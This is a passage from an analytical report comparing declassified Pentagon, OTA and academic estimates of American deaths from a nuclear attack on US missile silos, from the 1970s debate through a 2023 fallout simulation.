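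The Pentagon's own results support the lower figure. Two one-megaton warheads per silo destroyed 57 percent of the missiles and left 43 percent. If each warhead had the same, independent chance of success, a missile's chance of surviving one warhead was the square root of 0.43, or about 0.66. The attack assumed in September 1974, with one warhead per silo, would then have destroyed about 34 percent of the silos and left nearly 700 missiles to fire back.

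The heavier attacks destroyed more missiles, but even three-megaton warheads left about 210 ICBMs. An attack on silos alone would also have left the bombers and submarines untouched. These results overstated the attacker's success, because they assumed that no warhead failed and ignored "fratricide", in which the first explosions at a missile field destroy or deflect warheads that arrive moments later. To avoid fratricide, the attacker would need almost perfect timing across hundreds of targets.

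Drell and von Hippel concluded that any attack large enough to be militarily significant would kill millions. Foster asked what interest could lead Soviet leaders to stake their country's survival on an attack that would leave the United States with thousands of warheads on submarines and bombers.

The numbers support the first half of that conclusion a little less firmly than the second. Precisely placed low airbursts were about as good at destroying silos as surface bursts, so the attack with two 550-kiloton airbursts per silo should also have destroyed around 42 percent of the silos, with a million or two fewer deaths than the version with a surface burst. A more accurate missile can also destroy a silo with a smaller warhead. In principle, then, better missiles would let an attacker destroy more silos and kill fewer people, which was part of the Pentagon's case for building them. But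 two low airbursts per silo would probably still have killed more than a million people, and a Soviet planner would have had to trust the new missiles to work that well the first time anyone used them in war.

Supporters of Schlesinger's view could defend it even if the attack would not disarm the United States. Paul Nitze told the 1976 hearing that the Soviet Union might begin a controlled nuclear war by striking important military targets and sparing cities, if its leaders thought war was unavoidable. The Pentagon had also calculated the deaths from an attack on five bases used by heavy transport aircraft. The Soviet Union might want to destroy these bases if American supplies were helping its enemies win a war in Europe. One 200-kiloton cruise missile per base would kill 70,000 people. One 1.2-megaton submarine missile per base would kill 210,000, or 135,000 if the attacker moved the aim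 points to spare civilians.

Schlesinger's estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of deaths was about right for an attack like that but wrong for an attack on the missile force. Drell and von Hippel accepted that limited options could be useful but pointed out that the United States already had plenty of them without a new missile built to destroy silos. It could fire one missile or a hundred, and a new system would soon let crews change a Minuteman III's target in 36 minutes. A president who wanted to make a small reply could target an airfield or a naval base.

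They also thought such missiles would make war more likely. The Soviet Union kept about 75 percent of its deterrent power in ICBMs, compared with 25 percent for the United States. If Soviet leaders thought their silos were vulnerable, they might fire first in a crisis or adopt launch on warning. Schlesinger answered that the Soviet Union was building large, accurate missiles anyway. The United States could not allow it to have "a counterforce option that we ourselves lack", he said in a remark quoted by Time.

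Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the 1976 hearing, noted that some experts thought the new doctrine made nuclear war more likely and others thought it strengthened deterrence. "It can't be both ways", he said. Death estimates could not settle this disagreement, because the answer depended on what Soviet leaders would do. But the estimates did weaken one of Schlesinger's premises. He had wanted a president to be able to see a clear difference between a limited attack and an all-out one, which would be very hard if the limited attack killed between 5 and 20 million Americans.

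OTA later suggested that the uncertainty might deter an attack. *The Effects of Nuclear War* said that no government could predict with any confidence what a limited attack would do, and that even the smallest plausible consequences would be enormous. OTA also judged that a country might endure a counterforce attack, since the deaths would be on the scale of wars and epidemics that nations have survived.

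### The 1979 review

Wiesner's panel had recommended a broader study of nuclear war, and *The Effects of Nuclear War* was the result. OTA collected studies made between 1974 and 1978 by or for the Pentagon, ACDA and the intelligence agencies, and used only those that the agencies still considered valid. It did not run its own fallout calculations for an attack on silos.

These studies put deaths from a silo-only attack at between 2 million and 20 million within 30 days. OTA declined to choose a best estimate. Its analysts thought it more useful to show how the assumptions changed the answer, and they advised readers to pay more attention to the comparisons between attacks than to the absolute numbers. An appendix gives the results as percentages of the US population and identifies the attack behind each one. All four used two warheads on every silo:

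- 1 percent: two 550-kiloton low airbursts
- 3 percent: one 550-kiloton low airburst and one 550-kiloton surface burst
- 8 percent: one three-megaton low airburst and one three-megaton surface burst
- 10 percent: two three-megaton surface bursts

These are the same four attacks that the Pentagon reported in July 1975, and the results agree. The United States had about 216 million people in 1975, so 5.6 million deaths were 2.6 percent of the population and 18.3 million were 8.5 percent. OTA's 1979 range for silos alone is therefore almost certainly the Pentagon's 1975 calculation in another form, not an independent estimate. The September 1974 figure of 800,000 deaths is below the whole range.

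OTA doubted both the lowest and the highest estimates. The very low ones depended on unusually light winds, no surface bursts or nearly perfect shelter. A Pentagon study stated that its highest figure was based on larger weapons than US intelligence thought the Soviet Union had, probably a reference to the three-megaton warheads. OTA wrote that, for counterforce attacks in general, any toll below about 8 to 10 million required "quite optimistic assumptions". It considered the highest tolls plausible only if no crisis came before the attack, because a crisis would have given the government a chance to teach people about fallout.

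*Civil Defense Needs of High-Risk Areas of the United States* (Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues, 1979), a newer study from the research contractor System Planning Corporation, gives estimates between these limits. Its results appeared after OTA had finished its own analysis, so OTA could only add them in a footnote. The study estimated that, with the civil defence of the time, a counterforce attack would kill 8 to 12 million people without warning, or 5 to 8 million with warning. Of the official figures of the decade, these are probably the best guide to what analysts expected, but they are for a counterforce attack and should not be quoted as estimates for an attack on silos alone.

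### How shelter changes the wider estimates

According to OTA's appendix, differences in shelter account for almost all of the variation in estimated deaths from attacks on all nuclear forces. If everyone had only the protection of an ordinary house, a protection factor of 3, about 11 percent of the population would die. With the shelters that existed at the time, the figure was 7 percent. It fell to 3 percent if nine out of ten people reached a shelter with a factor of at least 10, and to less than 1 percent if the whole population had a factor of at least 25.

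The main text of *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives similar results in numbers of people, from 22 million deaths with the protection of ordinary houses to 2 million if everybody moved to a good shelter after the attack. OTA thought it more reasonable to assume that people would use existing shelters near their homes, which gave 14 million deaths.

The Pentagon's 1975 estimates for comprehensive attacks had shown the same thing. One estimate was 3.2 million deaths, assuming a surface burst and a low airburst on each silo and "good" shelter for the population. Another assumed only low airbursts, which make less fallout, but "poor" shelter, and came to 6.7 million deaths. The summary of these two attacks omits the weapons' yields, so shelter may not explain the whole difference.

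In the ACDA calculations, 3 percent of the population would die if people stayed at home and mostly reached good shelters, but more would die if the government evacuated the cities. After an evacuation, the toll would be 5 percent if two-thirds of the people in the countryside, including the evacuees, could find a shelter with a protection factor of 10 to 40, and 7 percent if only one-third could. Evacuees would escape the blast, but rural areas might have too little shelter for them.

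Fallout shelters would also do little for people beside the bases. OTA counted nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects of an attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York state, and more than 600,000 around Mather Air Force Base near Sacramento. These people would have had only a few minutes' warning. This is one reason good shelter might save a larger share of lives in a silo-only attack, where nearly everyone in danger would be downwind and have at least a few hours before the fallout arrived.

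People might not find shelter in those hours. OTA expected many to spend them looking for their families, without knowing how much time they had. Even people with training would do badly if they could not get to a shelter.

The government was not preparing for the sheltering that the studies assumed, either. Proxmire asked at the 1976 hearing why the administration wanted to cut the civil defence budget by about 25 percent if civil defence had become so important. Gerard Smith, who had led the American team in the first round of strategic arms talks, wrote that the new strategy would need a major civil defence programme to be credible, and he wondered whether Americans would support one.

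Broyles and Wigner thought the obstacle to civil defence was a lack of political will. They estimated that evacuation plans would cost $2.50 per person and blast shelters like China's $175. Drell did not dispute that shelters could save many lives, but he objected that a plan on paper was not a working system and that an enemy might see rehearsals for evacuating cities as preparation for a first strike. Without a working shelter and evacuation programme, estimates that assume poor shelter deserve more weight than those that assume good shelter.

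### The estimates side by side

In this table, "airburst" means a low airburst, at about the best height for destroying a silo, and PF means protection factor. Where OTA gave only percentages, the figures in millions assume a population of 216 million.

| Source of estimate | Attack | Shelter | Time limit | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Silos alone** | | | | |
| Pentagon, September 1974 | One 1-megaton airburst per silo | 35% of people at PF 50–100, 20% in basements, 45% at PF 3 | 30 days | 0.8 million |
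| Drell's chart, 1976 | One 1-megaton surface burst per silo | As above | 30 days | 3.0 million |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | Two 550-kiloton airbursts per silo | Probably a quarter less protection | 30 days | Under 4 million |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | One 550-kiloton airburst and one surface burst per silo | A quarter less protection | 30 days | 5.6 million |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | One 3-megaton airburst and one surface burst per silo | A quarter less protection | 30 days | 18.3 million |
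| Pentagon, July 1975 | Two 3-megaton surface bursts per silo | Probably a quarter less protection | 30 days | About 20 million |
| OTA review, 1979 | Range of studies from 1974 to 1978 | Varied | 30 days | 2–20 million |
| **All nuclear forces** | | | | |
| Schlesinger, March 1974 | Strike on military targets | None given | None given | "Hundreds of thousands" of casualties |
| Pentagon annual report, fiscal year 1976 | Limited counterforce attack | Evacuation near key bases, effective shelter elsewhere | None given | Well under 1 million, from fallout |
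| Pentagon, July 1975 | One airburst and one surface burst per silo, plus bases | Good | 30 days | 3.2 million |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | Two airbursts per silo, plus bases | Poor | 30 days | 6.7 million |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | Two 1-megaton surface bursts per silo, plus bases | Very poor | 30 days | 16.3 million |
| OTA review, 1979 | Counterforce attack | PF of at least 25 for everyone | 30 days | 2 million |
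| OTA review, 1979 | Counterforce attack | 90% of people at PF 10 or more | 30 days | 3% (about 6 million) |
| OTA review, 1979 | Counterforce attack | Cities evacuated, one-third to two-thirds of people at PF 10–40 | 30 days | 5–7% (11–15 million) |
| OTA review, 1979 | Counterforce attack | Existing shelters | 30 days | 14 million |
| OTA review, 1979 | Counterforce attack | PF 3 for everyone | 30 days | 22 million |
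| System Planning Corporation, 1979 | Counterforce attack, no warning | Existing civil defence | None given by OTA | 8–12 million |
| System Planning Corporation, 1979 | Counterforce attack, with warning | Existing civil defence | None given by OTA | 5–8 million |

None of these estimates includes deaths from starvation. A 30-day limit would exclude nearly all such deaths anyway, since people with some food at home would take longer than that to starve. The calculations also could not represent failed harvests, empty warehouses or lorry drivers staying at home. According to the appendix to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, analysts had not yet properly formulated the problem of whether a country could recover, let alone worked out how many more people would die if it did not.

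OTA's analysts named starvation "during the following winter" as one of the ways people might die in a nuclear war, and they thought the effects that nobody could calculate were at least as important as those in their tables. They gave no number for deaths from hunger after an attack on silos, and the figure of 20 million deaths does not include famine.

Years later, the Scientific American article *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* identified only one occasion on which the Pentagon had publicly discussed these deaths, the exchange of 1975. It added that even in the 1980 presidential campaign, when the vulnerability of the silos was a political issue, nobody mentioned the civilians an attack on them would kill.

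## Do the declassified secret estimates describe a silo-only attack?

None of the declassified secret estimates found so far gives a death toll for an attack on missile silos alone, with or without deaths from hunger. The best-known ones, from the 1950s and 1960s, are for all-out wars, and the narrowest are for attacks on every kind of military target.

The declassified estimates do not describe a silo-only attack, though they can look closer to one than they are because many of the weapons in them land on military bases. Some count deaths over a whole year, which is long enough for people to starve, while the Pentagon's later figures for silos stopped at 30 days.

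### The annual war reports

Starting in the mid-1950s, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and highly secret staff, estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. It worked for the National Security Council, where the president meets senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes the subcommittee's reports and reproduces the parts that the government has released. In the table, the details for 1958 come from the subcommittee's own summary (Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1958) and the rest from the Archive's account. A dash means that the account gives no detail.

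| Report | Imagined war | Targets in the United States | American deaths | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Four alternative Soviet attacks in 1960 | New York and Washington first | 46 million with air defences ready, otherwise 85 million | – |
| 1958 | Surprise Soviet attack in mid-1961 | 398 weapons on military targets, 87 on other targets, 68 misses | 50 million | One year |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, with American forces on alert | – | 60 million, over half from radiation | One year |
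| 1961 | Surprise Soviet attack in autumn 1963 | Bomber bases first | 48–71 million | Immediate deaths only |
| 1962 | Two wars in 1965 that grow out of fighting in Vietnam | Nuclear forces first, then cities and industry | Millions | – |
| 1963 | Several wars between 1964 and 1968 | – | "High casualties" | – |

The war in the 1958 report begins when the Soviet Union sets off two eight-megaton bombs hidden in its diplomatic offices in Washington and New York. Bombers and missiles follow over the next 30 hours. A total of 553 weapons explode on or near the United States, with a combined yield of 2,186 megatons. About 72 percent of the weapons hit military targets, but they account for only half of the yield. The 68 misses add 618 megatons, more than the combined yield of the weapons that hit non-military targets. The subcommittee thought the misses would do little blast damage but would add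 significantly to the heat and fallout.

The military targets include bomber bases, air defences, headquarters and naval bases. Long-range missiles appear only briefly, when the Soviet attack destroys "three out of five ICBM sites" in the first half hour. The Minuteman fields that a silo-only attack would strike did not yet exist.

Twelve million Americans die at once in this war, and the total rises to 50 million over the following year, largely because of radiation. The Pentagon's 1975 calculation for an attack on silos and bases used about the same explosive power against the silos, roughly 2,100 megatons, and gave 16.3 million deaths. The two studies used different time limits for counting deaths and probably different assumptions about shelter, so the comparison is rough. But much of the difference in deaths must come from where the weapons landed.

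The 1959 report attributes more than 30 million deaths to radiation from all the weapons used in a general war. The Archive's account does not give the share from strikes on missile sites, so the figure cannot be used to estimate deaths from an attack on silos alone.

President Kennedy heard the 1961 report at a briefing on 20 July that year, during the Berlin crisis. His remark to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race", may have followed this briefing. The subcommittee's staff had written that the destruction would be so vast as "to practically defy accurate assessment", so the report's totals are rough estimates.

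The 1962 report comes closest to the kind of war that later interested Schlesinger. It describes two wars, one in which the Soviet Union strikes first to forestall an American attack and one in which the United States strikes first. Both open with attacks on nuclear forces but end with massive attacks on cities and industry, so a death toll for the whole war includes people killed in those later attacks. If the staff counted deaths from the opening phase separately, the count is most likely in the first volume of the report, which the Archive calls the most complete release of any of the annual studies. The Archive's account gives no such count and does not discuss food. A count for the opening phase would also include deaths from attacks on bomber and submarine bases, not just silos.

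The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) to the council again dealt with full nuclear exchanges. The subcommittee's staff found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even by striking first. Later that year they studied how a nuclear war might end early. Their cases included an American attack on Soviet nuclear forces and a conventional war that turned into a limited nuclear one. Colonel William Y. Smith, a military aide who read a late draft, warned that some readers might think the study "makes the unreal seem possible". The Archive's description gives no death toll for these smaller wars.

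### Did the 1958 total include starvation?

The Archive's overview of the 1958 report says that "exposure and starvation caused more deaths" where the attack destroyed housing and food. The subcommittee's own summary is less definite, saying that "where housing and food supplies were lost, the population also perished."

That could mean that people starved after losing their food, or that the same explosions and fallout killed the people and ruined their supplies. The summary's passage on the Soviet Union supports the second reading. The staff wrote there that losses of food and housing were "compensated by greater percentage population losses". In other words, enough food would remain for the survivors because so many people had died, but controlling and distributing it would be much harder.

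The staff expected many areas of the United States to have surplus food, but they expected severe shortages in the northeast, "causing famine until supplies could be brought in". They did not say how many people would die in this famine or estimate how long it would last. The total of 50 million may include some people who starved, but the summary does not show how many.

The summary's description of transport makes a quick end to the famine doubtful. Radiation would close so much of the country that only aircraft could deliver the most urgent supplies, and the transport system would not fully recover within a year. Feeding the northeast's survivors by air would be an enormous task for a country that had just lost much of its air force and a third of its workers. The staff seem to have recognized part of the problem, because they recommended reviewing the national stockpile so that it might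 hold food, medicine and tools at sites around the country.

This reasoning also applies poorly to a silo-only attack. In the 1958 scenario, there is enough food overall partly because 50 million people have died. After an attack on silos, most people in the cities would be alive and still need food, while fallout would have landed on farms. Such an attack could kill far fewer people but cause a much larger food problem relative to the number of dead.

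### Deaths from "military" targets

Some documents from the 1960s do separate attacks on military targets from attacks on cities. The clearest is a preliminary table, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), which comes from the papers of Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense. The National Archives released it in 1993. It gives these American deaths for a war four years in the future:

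| Who strikes first | Soviet targets in the United States | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Military, all groundbursts | 56 million |
| Soviet Union | Military, with airbursts against "soft" targets | 25 million |
| Soviet Union | Military and urban-industrial | 75 million |
| United States, without warning | Military, all groundbursts | 26 million |
| United States, after the Soviet side has usable warning | Military, all groundbursts | 49 million |

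The analysts assumed that about 80 percent of Americans would have improvised protection from fallout. Without it, they expected casualties to be 50 to 80 percent higher, depending on the kind of attack. That increase would raise the figure in the first line of the table to between 84 and 101 million deaths. The table has no time limit and does not mention food.

It also does not list the American targets. A second table, attached to the first, lists the targets that the United States would attack in the Soviet bloc in 1967, which gives a good idea of what officials meant by "military". Of 1,407 military aim points, 200 were bomber and support bases, 300 were for suppressing air defences and 240 were in the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies. The rest included naval bases, nuclear storage sites and 367 missile sites without hardened silos. Only 100 aim points, or 7 percent, were hardened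 ICBMs. A Soviet list of American targets would have had different proportions, with many more silos by 1966, but it would also have included air bases and ports next to cities.

The airburst line allows a rough inference about silos. "Soft" targets, such as airfields, have little protection against blast, so they do not include hardened silos. Switching to airbursts on soft targets cut American deaths from 56 million to 25 million, so at least 31 million of the deaths in the heavier attack came from groundbursts on targets other than silos. If the analysts kept groundbursts for the hard targets, as the label suggests, an attack on hard targets alone, with the same weapons, weather and shelter, would have killed fewer than 25 million Americans, because that figure also includes deaths from the airbursts on soft targets.

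That limit is slightly above the 2 to 20 million deaths that the Office of Technology Assessment later reported for an attack on silos. The agreement is not strong evidence, because the 1962 table does not give the number or size of the weapons.

An attack on military targets alone could cause most of the deaths expected from an attack that also aimed at cities. In the 1962 table, groundbursts on military targets alone kill three-quarters as many people as the combined attack. In 1958 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had similarly found that, for the Soviet Union, adding urban and industrial targets to a strictly military list raised casualties by about 50 percent, so the military list alone accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

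"Military" targets can be in the middle of cities. In the subcommittee's 1957 report, according to the National Security Archive, American bombers and missiles aimed only at military targets, but these included 74 government control centres, and some of the targets were in populated areas. The report called the deaths and destruction from the weapons' blast, heat and fallout a "bonus".

The category was still wide a decade later. William Burr's *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (2005) describes the American war plan as it stood in 1971. The plan's narrowest option covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, as well as the top military and political command centres. It used about 3,200 weapons against 1,700 installations. Presidents could withhold the strikes on command centres in Moscow and Beijing, but the option included them by default.

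*A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), by the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, also assumes an attack on military targets. The study compared ways of saving American lives in a war in the 1970s, such as shelters, missile defences and attacks on Soviet missiles before they could launch. Its analysts set the attack on military targets at about 2,500 megatons and then varied the weight of the attack on cities.

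They found that a full programme of fallout shelters would reduce deaths from the military attack to "a fairly small part of the total population", and they bought the shelters first in every later calculation. The programme would have provided 240 million spaces for $5.2 billion. That result supports the case for shelters made in the 1970s debate, but the country did not have the full programme. The 2,500-megaton attack was also aimed at military targets of all kinds, so even an exact death toll from this study would not be the toll of an attack on silos alone.

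### An admitted underestimate

Some of the secret estimates left out fallout. *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict* (Burr, 2023), a survey of the declassified record, describes a 1969 study that officials prepared for arms control talks with the Soviet Union. The study estimated scores of millions of deaths on each side. The officials acknowledged that they had "underestimated the resulting fatalities", because they counted only deaths from blast damage and ignored radiation and mass fires.

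A count like this understates the deaths from a war against cities, though the total is still enormous. It would be nearly worthless for an attack on silos, where fallout would cause most of the deaths. An analyst who applied the 1969 method to the missile fields would wrongly conclude that the attack would hardly harm civilians.

Burr's survey also shows how much the death toll depends on the choice of targets. In 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that if 100 Soviet missiles survived an American first strike and the Soviet Union fired them at cities, they could kill about 50 million Americans directly, even with fallout protection. That is more than twice the toll the Pentagon estimated in 1975 for its heaviest hypothetical attack on silos, which used over 2,000 warheads.

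The estimated death tolls for general war grew as the Soviet Union built more missiles. A 1967 report by several US agencies estimated that a Soviet first strike could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and would be able to kill 91 million by 1968. This increase is not evidence of how many people an attack on silos alone would kill.

### What is still secret

As of January 2023, Burr found that official estimates from the 1980s and later were unavailable, with rare exceptions. The Defense Department had also refused to release some estimates from the 1960s and 1970s. It was unclear whether the government still made such estimates.

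The missing years include those when officials tried hardest to plan smaller attacks. Presidents Carter and Reagan ordered planners to reduce civilian deaths, and the planners wrote studies on the subject that remain classified. In 2013 the Obama administration began applying the laws of war on proportionality to nuclear targeting, which may have required new estimates. These studies would probably be more useful for judging an American attack on Russia than a Russian attack on the United States, because American planners choose targets only for American weapons.

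A 1969 study might be more relevant. In July of that year, Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, asked the Pentagon how well American forces could deter and respond to Soviet attacks that were "less than all-out" or meant to disarm the United States. He also asked for a range of possible outcomes. An attack on the missile fields would fit that request well. According to Burr, the study was still classified in 2005, and historians knew its conclusions only through a later official history, which summarized its findings on command centres.

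The government has released the annual war reports slowly and in pieces. The National Security Archive needed more than 12 years to obtain the summaries. By 2014 the government had not declassified any of the reports in full, and the Archive was still requesting the first volumes of the 1956, 1961 and 1963 reports.

A relevant number could also be in a document that is already public. The released parts of the 1962 and 1963 war reports are long, and contractors wrote separate studies for the armed services. For example, *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970* (Hoffman, Averch and colleagues, 1963) is a study of attacks on nuclear forces, written for the Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The failure to find a silo-only total that includes famine is therefore not evidence that officials never made one, or that few people would starve.

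## What do independent studies find, and where does the "90 percent" claim come from?

Most official estimates from the 1980s and later are still secret, so the best newer figures come from researchers outside the government. Two Princeton University studies estimate American deaths in detail. In 1986 Daugherty and colleagues calculated that an attack on all US nuclear forces would kill 13 to 34 million people, with 2.4 to 15 million deaths if only the silos were struck. In 2023 Sébastien Philippe simulated an attack on today's silos for Scientific American and found that it would kill 340,000 to 4.6 million people, depending on the weather. Neither study supports the popular claim that fallout from strikes on the silos would kill 90 percent of Americans.

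### An attack on 1,215 targets

By their own account, Daugherty and colleagues were the first people outside the mostly classified world of government analysis who could make this kind of calculation. Their imaginary Soviet attack used 2,839 warheads with a combined yield of 1,342 megatons. That was perhaps a third of the warheads on Soviet long-range missiles and bombers, and a quarter of their explosive power. The targets were:

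- 1,016 silos and 100 launch centres, each hit by a 500-kiloton low airburst and a 500-kiloton surface burst
- 34 bases for bombers and refuelling aircraft, each hit by a one-megaton surface burst and 14 airbursts of 200 kilotons
- 16 naval bases and nine nuclear weapon depots, each hit by a one-megaton airburst and a one-megaton surface burst
- 40 command posts, radio transmitters, satellite terminals and warning radars, each hit by a one-megaton airburst, with an added surface burst on seven of them, including the White House and the Pentagon

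The 14 airbursts around each air base were meant to destroy aircraft that had just taken off. They would kill everyone within 8 to 11 miles of the base. Some of these bases were outside large cities, such as Sacramento, Fort Worth, Chicago and Phoenix.

The researchers left out the airfields that bombers would disperse to in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force sent bombers to 40 civilian airports, many of them near major cities. Adding such airports to the target list would have greatly increased the number of deaths.

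### Blast and fire

The researchers used two models to estimate deaths near the explosions, both based on Hiroshima. The overpressure model, the standard one in government studies, assumes that any given peak blast pressure would kill the same share of people as it did in Hiroshima. It also covers burns, because burns and blast injuries in Hiroshima became less common with distance in much the same way.

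The conflagration model follows an argument by the physicist Theodore Postol that a megaton explosion over a city would start fires that merged into one enormous fire before people could escape. The fire at Hiroshima reached a little over a mile from the centre. For a one-megaton airburst, Daugherty and colleagues tried fire radii of about 5, 7.5 and 9 miles. They assumed that everyone within the radius would die, except in the outermost mile or so, where half would die and a third would be badly hurt. For airbursts of this size, the model gives 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the overpressure model.

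The choice between the models greatly affects the estimated deaths at bases near cities but hardly changes the estimate for silos. Blast and fire would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people at the silos and 4.2 to 6.7 million at the bomber bases, even though the silos and launch centres would receive 83 percent of the attack's explosive power.

The researchers separately calculated the deaths from one-megaton airbursts over 99 bases, depots and command sites, leaving out the silos. Between 3 and 19 million people would die, even though this attack would use less than a tenth of the explosive power aimed at the silos in the larger attack. An attacker would therefore avoid many civilian deaths by striking only silos, though millions of people could still die.

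### Fallout

The researchers calculated fallout with the Pentagon's WSEG-10 program and Pentagon data on wind speed and direction at five altitudes on a "typical day" of each month. They simulated the attack with winds for February, May, August and October.

They then varied the LD50 and the risk of cancer. To count cancers, they assumed that people would leave their shelters after two weeks and have an average protection factor of 3 from then on. Their results for the whole attack, in millions of deaths, were:

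| Cause of death | Overpressure model | Conflagration model |
|---|---|---|
| Blast and fire | 7 | 16 |
| Radiation sickness, LD50 of 450 rads | 5–6 | 4–5 |
| Radiation sickness, LD50 of 350 rads | 7–8 | 6–7 |
| Radiation sickness, LD50 of 250 rads | 9–14 | 8–12 |
| Fatal cancers, low risk | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Fatal cancers, high risk | 4–8 | 3–7 |
| Total | 13–28 | 20–34 |

The range within each row for radiation sickness and cancer comes from differences in the winds. The conflagration model gives slightly fewer radiation deaths because the fires have already killed some of the people the fallout would reach. The published range of 13 to 34 million deaths covers both models. Total casualties, including injuries and illness, would be 25 to 64 million.

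### The 1986 figure for silos alone

Daugherty and colleagues also broke the attack into its parts, attributing 2.4 to 15.0 million deaths to the strikes on silos and launch centres, nearly all from fallout. Total casualties would be 4.0 to 31.8 million. The lowest figures are for August winds and the highest for February. Strikes on the other targets would cause more fallout deaths in August than in February.

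Unlike the Pentagon's, these totals include people who would die of cancer years later. For a fairer comparison, the researchers left out cancers and used the Pentagon's LD50 of 450 rads. They then estimated 4.9 million deaths with February winds. In 1975 the Pentagon had estimated 5.6 million for a similar attack with slightly larger warheads and March winds.

That agreement shows that outsiders could reproduce the official result, but it is weaker evidence that the result is correct than it seems. The Princeton group used a Pentagon fallout program and Pentagon wind data, so an error in either could have affected both figures.

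The estimate of 15 million deaths from a silo-only attack assumes the same winds and bombs as the estimate of 4.9 million. It is three times as high because it assumes that a much smaller dose of radiation is enough to kill and that radiation causes more cancers. These are the most pessimistic assumptions about radiation, and the death toll would take decades to reach 15 million.

### Why the 1986 total is higher than the Pentagon's

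The low end of the Princeton range for all nuclear forces, 13 million, is close to the high end of the Pentagon's range of 3 to 16 million. Daugherty and colleagues gave several reasons why the Pentagon's estimates were lower. They thought its lowest figure depended on the optimistic assumptions about shelter that the congressional panel had criticized. Its highest figure assumed shelter much like that in the Princeton study, but the Pentagon used only the overpressure model, set the LD50 at 450 rads and ignored cancer.

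The Pentagon also left out most of the command sites, weapon depots and naval ports on the Princeton list. Some of the ports had become nuclear targets only recently, when the Navy began deploying long-range cruise missiles on ships.

The Pentagon's choice of March winds raised its estimate, since they tend to cause more deaths from attacks on silos, and so did the yield of the weapons. Its 16.3 million deaths came from an attack with about 2,100 megatons on the silos, all at the surface. The Princeton attack used 1,116 megatons on silos and launch centres, half of it in low airbursts, and still killed as many people or more in most versions. The longer target list and the deadlier fire model probably account for most of the difference. Neither has much to do with silos, so the Princeton total of 13 to 34 million deaths is no reason to raise the Pentagon's estimates for silos alone.

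### 365 attacks on today's silos

Philippe had a detailed archive of real weather and computers fast enough to use it, which the 1986 group lacked. He worked with Ivan Stepanov, the lead developer of a commercial program called Nuclear War Simulator. Their 2023 journal article on China's new silos, *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, explains the method. *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, an online map by the Brown Institute and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, gives the settings and results for the simulated attacks on American silos.

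Each simulation begins with an 800-kiloton warhead exploding at ground level on every one of the 450 American silos. Each explosion makes a cloud of debris about 10 miles tall, which the program fills with particles of many sizes. Most of the particles are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, but the larger ones carry most of the radioactivity. With the mix of sizes the researchers chose, half the radioactivity is on particles wider than about a twentieth of a millimetre, which would typically reach the ground within a day.

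A US government computer program called HYSPLIT then tracks the particles for 48 hours, using the winds that weather services recorded at each height on the day in question, updated every three hours. It also accounts for particle size and rain. For a 300-kiloton explosion, Philippe and Stepanov found that about 80 percent of the radioactivity starts between 5 and 9 miles up. The jet stream blows at those heights and can carry fallout hundreds of miles in a few hours.

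The researchers calculate the dose from fallout on the ground by taking the dose rate one hour after detonation and reducing it over time by the t^(−1.2) rule. In the Chinese study, they assumed that fission supplied half of the yield and added up the dose over two weeks. In the American simulations, they added it up over four days.

They then divide this outdoor dose by a protection factor that depends on how built-up the area is. In the Chinese study, they assigned a factor to each eighth of the population. In the countryside, one-eighth had no protection, most people had a factor of 3 and the best-protected eighth had 7.2. The average was 3.2 in the countryside, 4.5 in suburbs and 9.0 in cities. The American simulations also accounted for population density and building height, though American buildings would give somewhat different factors.

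Finally, the researchers estimate the chance of death, assuming that a dose of about 4 grays, or 400 rads, kills half of the people who receive it. Suppose the outdoor dose in a rural area is 12 grays, and people there have the protection factors from the Chinese study. Nearly everyone in the eighth of people with no protection would die. People with a factor of 3 would receive 4 grays, and about half of them would die. People with a factor of 7.2 would receive 1.7 grays, and most would live. Overall, about half of the area's people would die.

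Philippe simulated the attack once for each day of 2021. The average death toll was 1.4 million, with a range from 340,000 for an attack on 1 July to 4.6 million for one on 2 December. In the text of the Scientific American article, he wrote that radiation would kill "several million" people even if they were warned and could shelter for at least four days, and that the number could be twice as high without shelter. "Several million" fits the worst days of the year better than the average one. *Under the Nuclear Cloud* gives an average of 1 to 2 million.

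The wind made more difference than the older studies suggest. The Pentagon had found three times as many casualties in March as in June, but it used average winds for each month. Philippe's worst day was more than 13 times as deadly as his mildest. The National Research Council gives a range of 10 to 100 for the uncertainty in casualties from a single weapon. Philippe's ratio is near the bottom of that range, which covers more than the weather.

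His figures count only deaths from radiation sickness. They leave out cancers that develop later and people killed by the explosions, though the 1986 results suggest that explosions around silos would kill few people. The method also omits radiation from contaminated food, water and air.

The assumption that every warhead explodes on the ground probably raises the estimates. Philippe and Stepanov note that newer fuses let a warhead destroy a silo by exploding slightly above it. They calculated that such a burst would produce between 25 and 100 percent as much local fallout as a surface burst, and 50 percent on average.

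### Why the two studies give different numbers

It makes no sense to compare the 13 to 34 million deaths of 1986 with the 1.4 million of 2023, because most of the bases and command sites in the older attack are missing from the newer one. The 1986 figure for silos is a better match, but the two attacks still differ in many ways:

| | Daugherty and colleagues, silos only | Philippe in Scientific American |
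|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,016 silos and 100 launch centres | 450 silos |
| Weapons on each target | One 500-kiloton low airburst and one 500-kiloton surface burst | One 800-kiloton surface burst |
| Total yield | 1,116 megatons | 360 megatons |
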